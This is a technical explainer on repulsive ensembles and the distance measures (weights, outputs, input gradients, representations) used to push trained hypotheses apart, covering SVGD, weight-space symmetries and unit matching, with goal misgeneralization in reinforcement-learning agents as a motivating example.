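# Measuring the distance between learned hypotheses in order to push them apart: weights, outputs, input gradients and representations

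## What it means to push learned hypotheses apart

Machine learning systems learn from a finite set of examples, which rarely determines a single rule. Several rules can fit the same data equally well but give different outputs on inputs the data don't cover. One response is to train a set of candidates together and push them apart, so that the set covers more of the rules the data allow. Statisticians and machine learning researchers developed methods for doing this mainly to estimate how far they should trust a prediction. The same methods are relevant to the AI safety question of whether a trained system has learned the goal its designers intended or another goal that coincided with it in training.

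A *hypothesis* is one trained candidate for the rule or goal behind the data. It may be a classifier that labels inputs, a policy that chooses actions, or a reward function that scores outcomes. A *population* is a set of hypotheses, called *members*, that are trained together. Pushing members apart requires a way to measure the distance between them, and choosing that measure is most of the difficulty.

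### When the data leave the rule open

Researchers call this situation underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. It found that such predictors behaved very differently after deployment, in cases from medical imaging, language processing and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) bases its definition on the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data.

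*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, so its accuracy fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the label. Nothing in the training data could have indicated that shape was the intended feature.

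An even smaller example has only four possible inputs. Let x = (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and x₂ is shape (+1 for a circle, −1 for a square). The training data contain only red circles, labelled +1, and blue squares, labelled −1. The colour rule f = x₁ and the shape rule f = x₂ both fit these data perfectly. They disagree only on red squares, where the colour rule gives +1 and the shape rule −1, and on blue circles, where the colour rule gives −1 and the shape rule +1. More red circles or blue squares would therefore not help to choose between them. Every weighted sum f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ + w₂ = 1 also fits perfectly, so the candidates form a line in the space of weights (w₁, w₂), with the colour rule at (1, 0) and the shape rule at (0, 1).

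The colour rule alone gives no sign that red squares are a problem. Someone who holds both rules can see that they give different answers for red squares, and can ask for a label or wait for one before acting.

The simplest way to get several hypotheses is to train the same network several times from different random starts. This is a *plain ensemble* (the literature's "deep ensemble"). Nothing in the training pushes its members apart, so they may all learn the same rule. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, in effect ran an image version of the colour and shape example. They trained a feedforward network, a 20-layer residual network and a vision transformer, from ten random starts each, on pictures in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the cues conflicted.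 The networks relied on colour far more than on any other cue. For the feedforward network and the transformer, accuracy at naming the colour was close to 100%, while accuracy on every other cue was 33.3%, which is chance with three classes. The residual network's results were less extreme.

Scimeca and colleagues found solutions based on the other cues only when they also trained on the conflicting pictures, with labels that followed the neglected cue. Their explanation is that solutions built on simple cues fill a far larger volume of *weight space*, the space in which each point is one setting of a network's parameters, so ordinary training nearly always ends at one of them. On this data, ten independent runs mostly produce the same hypothesis.

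More recently, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found the same preference for the easy cue in small networks trained to name shapes whose texture strongly predicted the answer. A convolutional network reached 89.4% accuracy where texture and shape matched and 5.6% where they conflicted; a small vision transformer reached 100% and 3.8%. Starting the convolutional network's training with random textures raised its accuracy on the conflicting images to 81.2%. Training can therefore override the preference, but only if somebody already knows which cue to scramble. Pushing members apart is appealing largely because it doesn't require that knowledge.

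Changing only the random seed sometimes produces agents with different preferences. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Of 100 agents that differed only in random seed, most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. With a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Exactly one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. A random ten of those 512 would include that agent about one time in fifty, so training a few agents with different seeds is a poor way to search for unusual goals.

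D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, explain that the variety in a plain ensemble depends largely on chance. It comes from random starts, the noise of training on small batches, and the number of separate optima that training happens to reach. Nothing stops two members from reaching the same optimum. D'Angelo and Fortuin also argue that larger networks depend less on where they start, which would make the problem worse with scale. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, count plain ensembles among the most widely used practical methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, but warn that they understate it when members collapse to similar functions.

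### The update

*Repulsion* is a term in the training update that pushes each member away from members similar to it. Write wᵢ for the parameters of member i. In its simplest form, the update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε [ ∇ fit(wᵢ) − β Σⱼ ∇ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ]

where ε is the step size, the sum runs over the members of the population, and both gradients are taken with respect to wᵢ. The first gradient points in the direction that most improves the member's fit to the data. The function k is a *kernel*: it scores the similarity of two members and is highest when they coincide. Its gradient points towards greater similarity, so the minus sign turns it into a push away. The number β sets the strength of the push, and at β = 0 the population is a plain ensemble again.

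Methods differ in how they handle the fit gradients and the repulsion. In *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, Liu and Wang (2016) have each member follow an average of the members' fit gradients, weighted by similarity. D'Angelo and Fortuin leave every member its own fit gradient and divide the repulsion by the member's summed similarity to the population. The Bayesian justification for this choice requires β = 1, though Haußmann and colleagues note that practitioners can tune β to get more or less diversity. Particle physicists use repulsive ensembles, for instance, to approximate scattering amplitudes and to calibrate energy measurements.

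In the colour and shape example, the two terms barely conflict. The fit depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, so two members can move apart along the line of perfect solutions without losing accuracy. In general, one hopes that repulsion will spread members out only where the data don't constrain them.

### How far the force reaches

The usual kernel is k = exp(−d²/h), where d is the distance between two members and h is a width. The force is the slope of this curve:

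F(d) = (2d/h) · exp(−d²/h)

At d = 0 the force is zero because the kernel is flat at its top. Two identical members therefore get no push apart, even though they most need separating, but in practice different random starts keep members from being identical. Setting the derivative of F to zero gives 1 − 2d²/h = 0, so the force peaks at d = √(h/2), where it equals about 0.86/√h. It then fades quickly, to 45% of the maximum at twice the peak distance, about 5% at three times and about 0.2% at four times.

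The width h therefore determines which pairs repel each other. If h is tiny, members repel each other only when they almost touch. Liu and Wang point out that as h goes to zero, the repulsion vanishes and every member climbs to its nearest optimum. A huge h also removes the repulsion, because the kernel is then nearly flat everywhere. For a pair at a given distance d, the repulsion is strongest when h = d², so a sensible width has to adjust to the distances between members.

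This is why Liu and Wang use the median rule, which sets h = med²/log n, where med is the median distance between pairs, recomputed at every step, and n is the number of members. A pair at the median distance then has similarity exp(−log n) = 1/n. A member's similarities to all the others add up to about 1, the same as its similarity to itself, so its own gradient and the influence of the rest of the population roughly balance. For ten members, the force peaks at a little under half the median distance. If the population bunches up, the median falls and the peak force grows.

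The median rule is convenient, but its record is mixed. In its favor, D'Angelo and Fortuin found that a width that adapts during training beat a single tuned constant. But Melcher, Weissmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Kernel Selection for Stein Variational Gradient Descent* that the rule lacks theoretical justification and gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. They ran Liu and Wang's method with 200 members on a bell-shaped target in eight dimensions. Along the first dimension, where the true variance was 1, the median rule produced a variance of 0.48, while a method that learns a separate width for each dimension produced 0.97. In a one-dimensional test, the two methods did about equally well. Eight dimensions is still very few compared with a neural network, which can have millions of weights.

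No choice of width can make up for a distance that measures unimportant differences. The median rule rescales any distance so that a typical pair of hypotheses gets similarity 1/n, whether or not the two differ in anything important.

### Two ways a distance can fail

The distance between two members can be large even when they behave alike. Suppose a network computes f = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with parameters (a, b₁, b₂). The settings (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0) both give exactly the colour rule, because the two minus signs cancel, but they are 2.83 apart in weight space. The shape rule at (1, 0, 1) is only 1.41 from the first setting, half the distance between the two copies of the colour rule. Distance between members that behave the same is *redundant diversity*; D'Angelo and Fortuin speak of "a false sense of diversity".

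A distance can also be small between members that would act differently. The colour rule and the shape rule both give +1 on red circles and −1 on blue squares, so the distance between their outputs on the training inputs is zero. No force then pushes them apart, even though they are the two hypotheses one most wants to separate. If every pair in the population has zero distance, the median distance is also zero and the median rule gives no usable width. D'Angelo and Fortuin acknowledge more generally that distances between functions on a subset of inputs need not resemble the true distances.

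Members have different weights when their parameter lists differ, different predictions when their outputs differ on some stated set of inputs, and different behaviour when they make different decisions in situations they actually meet. In the earlier example of the plain sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the members (1, 0) and (3, −2) both fit the training data perfectly. On a red square the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 5, so their weights and numerical predictions differ. But if the sign of the output decides the label, both label the red square positive, and they also agree on blue circles. Repulsion could push the second member out forever along the line of weights that fit the training data without changing any decision.

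It is harder to show that two agents have different goals, because behaviour depends on both what an agent pursues and how well it pursues it. Two agents that head for the gem at different speeds behave differently but share a goal. An agent that seeks yellow things can also behave identically to one that seeks lines in every training maze, because the yellow line there satisfies both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured capability and preference separately. They measured capability by the length of an episode, and found that a trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps and a random one in about 96. They measured preference by the share of test mazes in which the agent picked up one object before the other. They counted 80% as a full preference because agents stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time.

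Even a direct test can mislead. The agents that chose a green line over a yellow gem seemed to be seeking a shape, but the researchers think they had learned to find the line mainly through the network's green colour channel. Yellow reaches the network as equal signals in the red and green channels. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, and the researchers had expected a tighter fit.

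Researchers can measure d between networks' weights, outputs, input gradients or representations, and whether the colour and shape rules are close together or far apart depends on which they choose.

| Where to measure d | What it compares | Colour rule against shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Lists of parameters | 1.41 for f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ |
| Weights, symmetries removed | Parameters, after cancelling changes that leave behaviour intact | Above 0, while copies of one rule fall to 0 |
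| Outputs on training inputs | Predictions on the labelled data | 0 |
| Outputs on unlabelled inputs | Predictions on extra inputs without labels | 2 on each red square or blue circle; 0 if there are none |
| Internal representations | Activations of a chosen hidden layer | Depends on the layer; 0 if both networks encode colour and shape identically there |
| Input gradients | Derivative of the output with respect to the input | (1, 0) against (0, 1), at right angles on every input |
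| Reward functions | Scores for outcomes | Above 0 only if the comparison includes red squares or blue circles |
| Policies, by what they do | Features of conduct that the designer chooses | Large if the designer counts red squares collected; possibly 0 if the designer counts steps |

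## Repulsion between weights, and the symmetries that mislead it

The simplest way to compare two networks is to take the straight-line distance between their lists of parameters, d = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. This needs no inputs and takes very little computation. In theory, under the right conditions, networks that repel each other in weight space spread out into a fair sample of the weight settings that the data support. But for every network, an enormous number of different weight settings produce the same function.

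### Members as samples from the posterior

Bayesian statistics gives every setting of the weights a probability in the light of the data, the *posterior*:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the training labels if w is the true setting. The second is the *prior*, which is how plausible w was before any data arrived, and it usually favours small weights. Ordinary training finds one peak of the posterior. A Bayesian wants members spread across the whole posterior, with more of them where the probability is high, so that the average of their predictions approximates the average over all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability.

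Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), the method of Liu and Wang, moves a population towards that goal. Let ρ be the density of the population in weight space and π the posterior. The mismatch between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(ρ‖π) = ∫ ρ(w) log[ρ(w)/π(w)] dw

which is zero only when the two agree. At each step Liu and Wang pick, from a family of smooth movements built out of the kernel, the one that reduces this divergence fastest. The result is

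wᵢ ← wᵢ + (ε/n) Σⱼ [ k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ∇ log π(wⱼ) + ∇ⱼ k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ]

where ∇ⱼ is the derivative with respect to wⱼ. The first term is the similarity-weighted average of gradients mentioned earlier, under which close neighbours climb together and distant members hardly affect each other. The second term is the repulsion, with a plus sign because the derivative is now taken with respect to the other member. With a single member, the similarity is 1 and its derivative is 0, which leaves ordinary training. The members need not be classifiers: *Stein Variational Policy Gradient* (2017) applied the same update to the parameters of policies.

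D'Angelo and Fortuin object to the averaging in the first term. They argue that when the posterior has many peaks, similarity in weight space is a poor guide to whose gradient a member should follow. Their update, *Wasserstein gradient descent* (WGD), omits the averaging, and its derivation shows why repulsion can amount to sampling.

Suppose a member at w moves with velocity v(w). Members neither appear nor vanish, so the density changes only by flowing from place to place: ∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv). Substituting this into the divergence and integrating by parts gives

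dKL/dt = ∫ ρ v · ∇ log(ρ/π) dw

If v = −∇ log(ρ/π), the integrand becomes −ρ|∇ log(ρ/π)|², which is never positive. The divergence therefore keeps falling until ρ = π. Written out, the velocity is

v = ∇ log π − ∇ log ρ

The first part moves a member toward higher posterior density, and the second moves it away from places where the population is dense. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (Plehn, Butter and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same result through the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes drifting and diffusing particles. The equation's only steady state here is the posterior.

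Nobody knows the density ρ of a real population, only the positions of its n members. A *kernel density estimate* gets around this by centring a small bump of probability on each member and averaging the bumps, so that ρ(w) ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ k(w, wⱼ) up to a constant. The gradient of its logarithm turns the velocity into an update that a computer can run:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε [ ∇ log π(wᵢ) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ]

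The division by total similarity comes from differentiating a logarithm. The derivation also explains why the repulsion strength β has to be 1 for the members to sample the posterior π. For any other β, the population settles where ∇ log π = β ∇ log ρ, so ρ is proportional to π^(1/β). With β = 2, the members sample a flattened posterior that gives unlikely settings more weight than π does, which may suit someone who wants variety.

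SVGD follows a kernel-weighted average of the same velocity over the population. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the unknown density onto the kernel, so SVGD needs no density estimate.

### The limit in which this works

The kernel density estimate becomes exact only as the number of members goes to infinity, and D'Angelo and Fortuin claim convergence to the posterior only in that limit. The kernel width must also shrink as the number of members grows, but slowly enough that each kernel still overlaps many members.

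A kernel of fixed width makes the population too narrow, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the posterior is a bell curve with variance s². The kernel exp(−d²/h) is a bell curve with variance h/2, so a population with variance σ² has an estimated variance of σ² + h/2. The members stop moving when the estimate matches the posterior, at σ² = s² − h/2, so the population's variance is too small by h/2 however many members there are. If h exceeds 2s², the pull towards the peak is stronger than the repulsion at every distance, and all the members collapse onto one point.

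High dimensions cause worse trouble. Take a posterior with variance 1 in each of D dimensions, n members all equally far from one another, and the median rule, under which each pair has similarity 1/n. Inserting this into the SVGD update, one finds that pull and push balance when the population's variance in each dimension is

σ² = (log n) / D

For ten members and a million weights, this gives a variance of 0.0000023 instead of 1. WGD gives about half as much. No other width fixes this, because with members arranged this way, neither update can hold a variance above (n − 1)/D, which is 0.000009 here. The calculation is crude at small D. For 200 members in eight dimensions it gives 0.66, while Melcher and colleagues measured 0.48 along the first dimension of a different bell-shaped target. But it correctly predicts that the variance is too small, and real networks have far more dimensions.

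Several papers have documented this collapse. *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2017) proved that, for a Gaussian population, an upper bound on SVGD's repulsive force shrinks roughly as 1/√D. *Grassmann Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2022) describes the result as little more than gradient ascent on the posterior, which is what a plain ensemble does. *Augmented Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2023) names neural networks with millions of weights as a case where the problem occurs, and *Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024) found severe underestimates of the variance on high-dimensional Gaussians.

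There is some disagreement about the cause. *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow* (2022) attributes SVGD's collapse to the Gaussian kernel rather than the number of dimensions. In its test on a 20-dimensional bell curve, SVGD collapsed with that kernel but did well with linear movements. Linear movements happen to be ideal for a bell curve, though, and a neural network's posterior is nothing like one. The paper also reports good results when a neural network represents the movements, but that network has to be trained too. The theoretical paper *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (2026) finds that even with infinitely many members, SVGD's convergence guarantee weakens exponentially with dimension unless the posterior also becomes smoother. That conclusion relies on a conjecture that the rate derived in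 the paper is the best possible.

Even a perfect sample from the posterior might not contain a rare hypothesis. Such a sample represents each rule in proportion to its posterior probability, and Scimeca and colleagues attributed the dominance of colour to simple cues filling far more of weight space. If rules based on shape held 1% of the posterior, ten independent draws would include one of them only about 10% of the time. More data of the same kind doesn't help find rare rules either. In the training loss that Plehn and colleagues derive, the repulsion carries a factor of 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, so its share of the loss falls as the dataset grows. This is correct Bayesian behaviour, since more data should leave less uncertainty.

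An engineer can give up on sampling and increase β until the weights do move apart. It then matters which directions they can move in.

### One function, many settings of the weights

A *symmetry* is a change to a network's weights that does not change its outputs. In the previous section's example, two minus signs cancelled. Ordinary networks have several kinds of symmetry, and because of them, two sets of weights can be any distance apart and still compute the same function.

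The best known symmetry is permutation. A hidden layer passes on a weighted sum of its units' outputs, and the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, so swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of m distinct units therefore has m! weight settings that compute the same function, and these counts multiply across hidden layers. A small digit classifier with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units has 64! · 32! · 16! equivalent settings, or about 7 × 10¹³⁷.

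Rescaling applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute relu(z) = max(0, z). For any positive α, relu(αz) = α · relu(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Each unit therefore has an unbounded continuous curve of equivalent weights, whereas permutations give only separate copies. Tanh units have a more limited version of this symmetry. Flipping the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, which gives 2ᵐ copies for m units.

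The largest family appears where two linear layers follow one another with no nonlinearity between them. If the first multiplies by a matrix A and the second by a matrix B, the pair computes BAx. For any invertible matrix M,

(BM⁻¹)(MA)x = BAx

so the layers can become MA and BM⁻¹ without any effect on the output. If both layers are m by m, they have 2m² weights between them, and m² independent directions in which to move without changing the function. Half of all the movement available in those two layers is useless.

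The effect on distances is easy to see in a network with two hidden units and four weights:

f(x) = v₁ · relu(w₁x) + v₂ · relu(w₂x)

When (w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂) = (1, −1, 1, 2), the network's first unit is active for positive x, giving f(x) = x, and its second is active for negative x, giving f(x) = 2|x|. The table compares this network with three others, and the last column gives the force from the usual kernel with width h = 4.

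| Change | New weights | Function | Distance | Repulsive force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two units | (−1, 1, 2, 1) | Same | 3.16 | 0.13 |
| Rescale the first unit by 10 | (10, −1, 0.1, 2) | Same | 9.04 | 0.000000006 |
| Set v₂ to 0 | (1, −1, 1, 0) | Different: 0 for all negative x | 2 | 0.37 |

Of the three networks, only the one nearest the original behaves differently from it. At x = −3 it outputs 0, whereas the original outputs 6. Repulsion acts most strongly on this pair, which already behaves differently, and hardly at all on a pair that computes the same function at a distance of 9.04. Rescaling by a factor of 100 instead of 10 would increase that distance to 99.

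The symmetries make repulsion between weights less effective in two ways. Members that start as permuted copies of the same function are already far apart in weight space, so no force acts between them to move them to different functions. Plehn and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring repulsion between outputs. Members that start close together do repel each other, but they can move apart along a rescaling curve without changing the function.

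Suppose all the training inputs are positive. The data then fix only the product w₁v₁, so near the original setting the four weights can move in three directions without hurting the fit. Two of these directions only rescale one unit or the other, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The third changes the product w₂v₂, and with it the network's outputs on negative inputs, which the data don't constrain. A designer would want repulsion to move the weights in this third direction. Weight repulsion can do that, but it doesn't favor this direction over the other two.

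The prior helps a little. D'Angelo and Fortuin note that copies of a function fit the data equally well but are equally probable only if the prior also gives them equal density. The usual bell-shaped prior on each weight gives permuted copies equal density, since reordering the weights doesn't change their sizes, but it penalises lopsided rescaling. In the table, rescaling raises the sum of squares of the first unit's two weights from 2 to 100.01. A strong prior therefore stops members from moving very far apart by rescaling, but it doesn't remove any of the permuted copies.

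Permuted copies wouldn't affect an ideal sampler. Nearly every function that a given network can compute has the same number of copies, m!, so a perfect random draw of ten weight settings is also a perfect random draw of ten functions. The copies cause problems when researchers use the distance between a few members as a substitute for that draw, because the distance includes weight differences that don't change the function. Researchers can remove some of these differences by aligning the networks before measuring.

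### Forcing the last layer's weights apart

In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (July 2026), Gillis, Spadon and colleagues tested what happens when training succeeds in separating the weights. They used a kind of population that needs little compute. They trained one image network, froze it, and put 32 linear classifiers, or *heads*, on top of its last hidden layer. The heads share everything below them and start from different random weights. If the heads disagree about an image, the system treats the image as unfamiliar.

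The plain heads had almost identical weights. To separate them, Gillis and colleagues added a penalty on the squared cosine between the heads' weight vectors, which is smallest when the vectors are at right angles. They defined weight diversity as 1 minus the average absolute cosine. The cosine penalty serves the same purpose as the repulsive kernel, but it depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths.

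The table below shows their results. The OOD detection scores are the chance that the system rates a random unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a random familiar one, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the first two networks, "near" images come from classes of the CIFAR-10 photo collection left out of training, and "far" images are house numbers. For the third network, the unfamiliar images come from a standard suite of other image collections.

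| Frozen network | Weight diversity, plain → separated | Near detection | Far detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.037 → 0.981 | 0.646 → 0.656 | 0.697 → 0.685 |
| WRN-10-4, a stronger residual network | 0.038 → 0.970 | 0.746 → 0.771 | 0.845 → 0.869 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.273 → 0.991 | 0.812 → 0.843 | 0.858 → 0.892 |

On the small network, weight diversity rose from almost zero to almost its maximum, while detection changed by about 0.01, up in one case and down in the other. The stronger networks gained 0.02 to 0.03, a real but modest improvement for such a change in the weights. Detection improved somewhat more with a frozen language model that classified newsgroup posts, from 0.825 to 0.881 on posts with shuffled words.

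The heads' predictions differed very little, even though their weights had been pushed apart. Using the small network, Gillis and colleagues compared ten such heads with a plain ensemble of ten full networks and measured the variance of the predicted probabilities across members on familiar images. The variance was 0.054 × 10⁻³ for the heads and 22.1 × 10⁻³ for the ensemble, about 400 times as much.

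Each head has one weight vector per class, and the softmax function that turns its scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector u to all the class vectors of a head therefore raises every score equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If training added a different large vector to the class vectors of each of the 32 heads, with all 32 added vectors at right angles to one another, the penalty would fall almost to zero without changing any prediction. The penalty doesn't prevent this, but the study doesn't show whether it happened.

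A supplementary experiment on handwritten digits shows the problem more clearly. Each head had two layers, one that maps the frozen features to 32 numbers and a classifier on top. Gillis and colleagues applied the weight penalty to the lower layer, and it had almost no effect. Near detection was 0.887, against 0.888 for plain heads, and the variance of the predictions was 0.117 thousandths, against 0.124 thousandths. They explain that the classifier cancels the change in the layer below, just as the matrix M cancelled in the pair of linear layers.

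They then penalised correlations between the heads' *activations*, the 32 numbers that each lower layer produces from real images. Near detection rose to 0.944 with no loss of accuracy. The variance of the predictions rose about sixfold on average, but the spread across the ten runs was larger than the average. The increases were steadier when they also trained the shared network. Variance then rose from 0.023 thousandths with plain heads to 0.058 with the penalty, and near detection rose from 0.916 to 0.969.

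Diversity in the frozen setting rose from 0.015 to 0.520 by another of the paper's measures, linear centred kernel alignment, which compares activations. This measure ignores rotations and overall scaling of the activations but, contrary to the claim in the supplement, not every invertible linear map. It can therefore count some redundant diversity too, so the predictions are safer evidence.

Greater diversity in the predictions did not guarantee better detection either. On the small photo network, penalising the activations of ten heads raised the variance of their predictions from 0.054 to 9.3 thousandths, but near detection fell from 0.644 to 0.591 and far detection from 0.679 to 0.605. Gillis and colleagues attribute this to the weak features of the frozen network. If that network maps unfamiliar images to the same features as familiar ones, no head can separate them.

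On the stronger ResNet-18, the activation penalty beat the weight penalty, with 0.858 against 0.843 on near images and 0.912 against 0.892 on far ones. Too strong a penalty reduced near detection to 0.765. A simple detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images outperformed all the heads, at 0.887 and 0.934. The study tested only whether disagreement flags unfamiliar inputs, not whether two heads had learned different rules. Heads that share one set of frozen features can differ only in how they combine those features.

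### When the weights are nearly equal

Large weight distances say little about behaviour, but small ones do support a conclusion. A network's output changes continuously with its weights, so two networks with nearly equal weights compute nearly equal functions. For inputs and weights within fixed bounds, there is a constant L such that

|f(x; w) − f(x; w′)| ≤ L · ‖w − w′‖

How close the weights must be for the functions to be close depends on L. In the two-unit example, raising v₁ by 0.1 changes the slope for positive inputs from 1 to 1.1. In the rescaled copy, where w₁ is 10, the same step takes v₁ from 0.1 to 0.2 and doubles the slope. The two networks compute the same function before the step, but the rescaled one is ten times as sensitive to v₁. The size of the input also matters, because a small difference in slope produces a large difference in output if x is large enough.

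With that caution, near-equality in weight space is a useful warning that a population has collapsed. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found such a case. BatchEnsemble is a method for getting several members at close to the price of one. All members share a weight matrix W, and each member i multiplies it entry by entry by a simple matrix of its own:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

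The vector rᵢ rescales the rows of W and sᵢ rescales its columns. For a residual network with about 11 million parameters, four members used 11.2 million parameters in total, compared with 44.7 million for a plain ensemble.

Zamyatin and colleagues trained four members on handwritten digits, using the small network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. The cosine similarity between the members' weights was close to 1, and their predictions almost never disagreed on ordinary digits, corrupted digits or pictures of clothing. Four independently trained networks had much less similar weights and disagreed substantially.

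The same failure occurred in photo classification. BatchEnsemble's accuracy was 93.8%, against 94.1% for one network and 95.2% for a plain ensemble of four. Zamyatin and colleagues also measured how much the members disagreed on house-number images, which none of the networks had seen in training. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members predict the same probabilities, was 0.010 for BatchEnsemble and 0.277 for the plain ensemble. They caution that their networks were smaller and trained for less time than those in the paper that introduced BatchEnsemble, which reported better results. They didn't test whether the members would differ more if the networks were larger.

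The rescaling symmetry is a further problem for BatchEnsemble. In a ReLU network, ignoring biases, scaling a layer's outputs by positive factors has the same effect as scaling the next layer's inputs by those factors, so only the product of the two sets of factors affects the function. Many of a member's own parameters can therefore change without changing what it computes. Even if the members' weights had been far apart, one would still have had to check whether their predictions differed.

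Likewise, the evidence that the plain ensemble's members differed in that experiment is their disagreement on the test images. The low cosines between their weights add little, since a network and a copy of it with its units reordered can also have a low cosine. In the two-unit example, the cosine between the original and swapped weights is only 0.29, although the two networks agree on every input.

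## Removing the symmetries before measuring

Weight distance would be a better guide to behaviour if it were unaffected by changes that leave a network's function intact. In the two-unit example, we can achieve this by rescaling each unit so that its incoming weight has size 1, then ordering the units to bring the weights as close as possible to the original network's. The distance to the swapped copy falls from 3.16 to 0, and the distance to the rescaled copy falls from 9.04 to 0. The network with v₂ = 0, which computes a different function, remains at distance 2.

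In a real network, nobody knows the right order of the units in advance. Researchers either search for it by matching the units of one trained network to those of another, or build networks whose units cannot be reordered without changing the function the network computes.

### Matching units

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) matches two trained networks A and B by looking for the reordering π of B's units that minimises ‖w_A − π(w_B)‖. Reordering doesn't change the length of w_B, so this is the same as maximising the dot product w_A · π(w_B).

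The algorithm takes one hidden layer at a time. It scores every possible pair of units, one from each network, by adding the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights. A standard assignment solver then picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Each layer's scores depend on the pairings in the layers next to it, so the algorithm repeats its pass through the layers until no pairing changes, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. The result may not be the best pairing, because finding that is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers. A three-layer network with 512 units per layer already has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible reorderings.

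Ainsworth and colleagues also tried pairing units that have similar activations on the training data. This is easier to solve because each layer can be matched independently, but it needs data. Their method that takes the most computation searches for the reordering of units that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint between the two networks' weights.

They wanted to test a conjecture that Entezari and colleagues made in 2021: after a suitable reordering, a straight line of low loss joins most pairs of networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The *loss barrier* measures how far the loss rises along that line:

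B = max over λ of L((1 − λ)w_A + λπ(w_B)) − ½[L(w_A) + L(w_B)]

The networks between A and B usually perform badly without matching. Ainsworth and colleagues used matching to reduce the barrier to zero for digit classifiers and for wide residual networks on the CIFAR-10 photos. A barrier remained for residual networks of ordinary width, and matching reduced it by 67% on the much larger ImageNet collection. They constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering connects, so the conjecture can hold only for the solutions that training tends to find.

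Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) found in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* that matched networks do not lie close together. The table gives the average distances between matched networks and the barriers at the midpoint. A negative barrier means that the loss at the midpoint is lower than the average loss of the two networks.

| Network and data | Distance, unmatched | Distance, matched on weights | Barrier | Distance, matched on loss | Barrier |
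|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 photos | 799.5 | 746.5 | 0.035 | 799.8 | 0.060 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 photos | 710.8 | 661.1 | 0.167 | 711.1 | 0.119 |
| Feedforward, clothing | 121.9 | 100.0 | −0.183 | 118.3 | −0.342 |
| Feedforward, digits | 81.2 | 64.8 | −0.033 | 74.0 | −0.037 |

For the two photo classifiers, matching on weights removed only about 7% of the distance. If the two weight vectors have equal length and start at right angles, that reduction raises their cosine from 0 to about 0.13. Matching on loss produced similarly low barriers without reducing the distance.

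Ito and colleagues explain the result by splitting each layer's weight matrix into directions along which it amplifies its input by different amounts. Matching on weights mainly aligns the strongest directions, which contribute most to the layer's output, and leaves the weak ones unaligned. If they are right, much of the distance that remains after matching lies in directions that hardly affect what the network computes. This would be a problem for repulsion, which would push along those directions as readily as along any others.

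### Transformers and low-rank adapters

Reordering units removes only some of a transformer's symmetries. An attention layer scores the relevance of one token's vector y to another's, x, as (Qx) · (Ky), where Q and K are learned matrices. For any invertible matrix M, replacing Q with MQ and K with (M⁻¹)ᵀK leaves every score unchanged. Permutations are a tiny fraction of the possible M. Comparing the products QᵀK, instead of Q and K separately, cancels M, at least in attention layers that don't transform Qx and Ky by position before taking their dot product.

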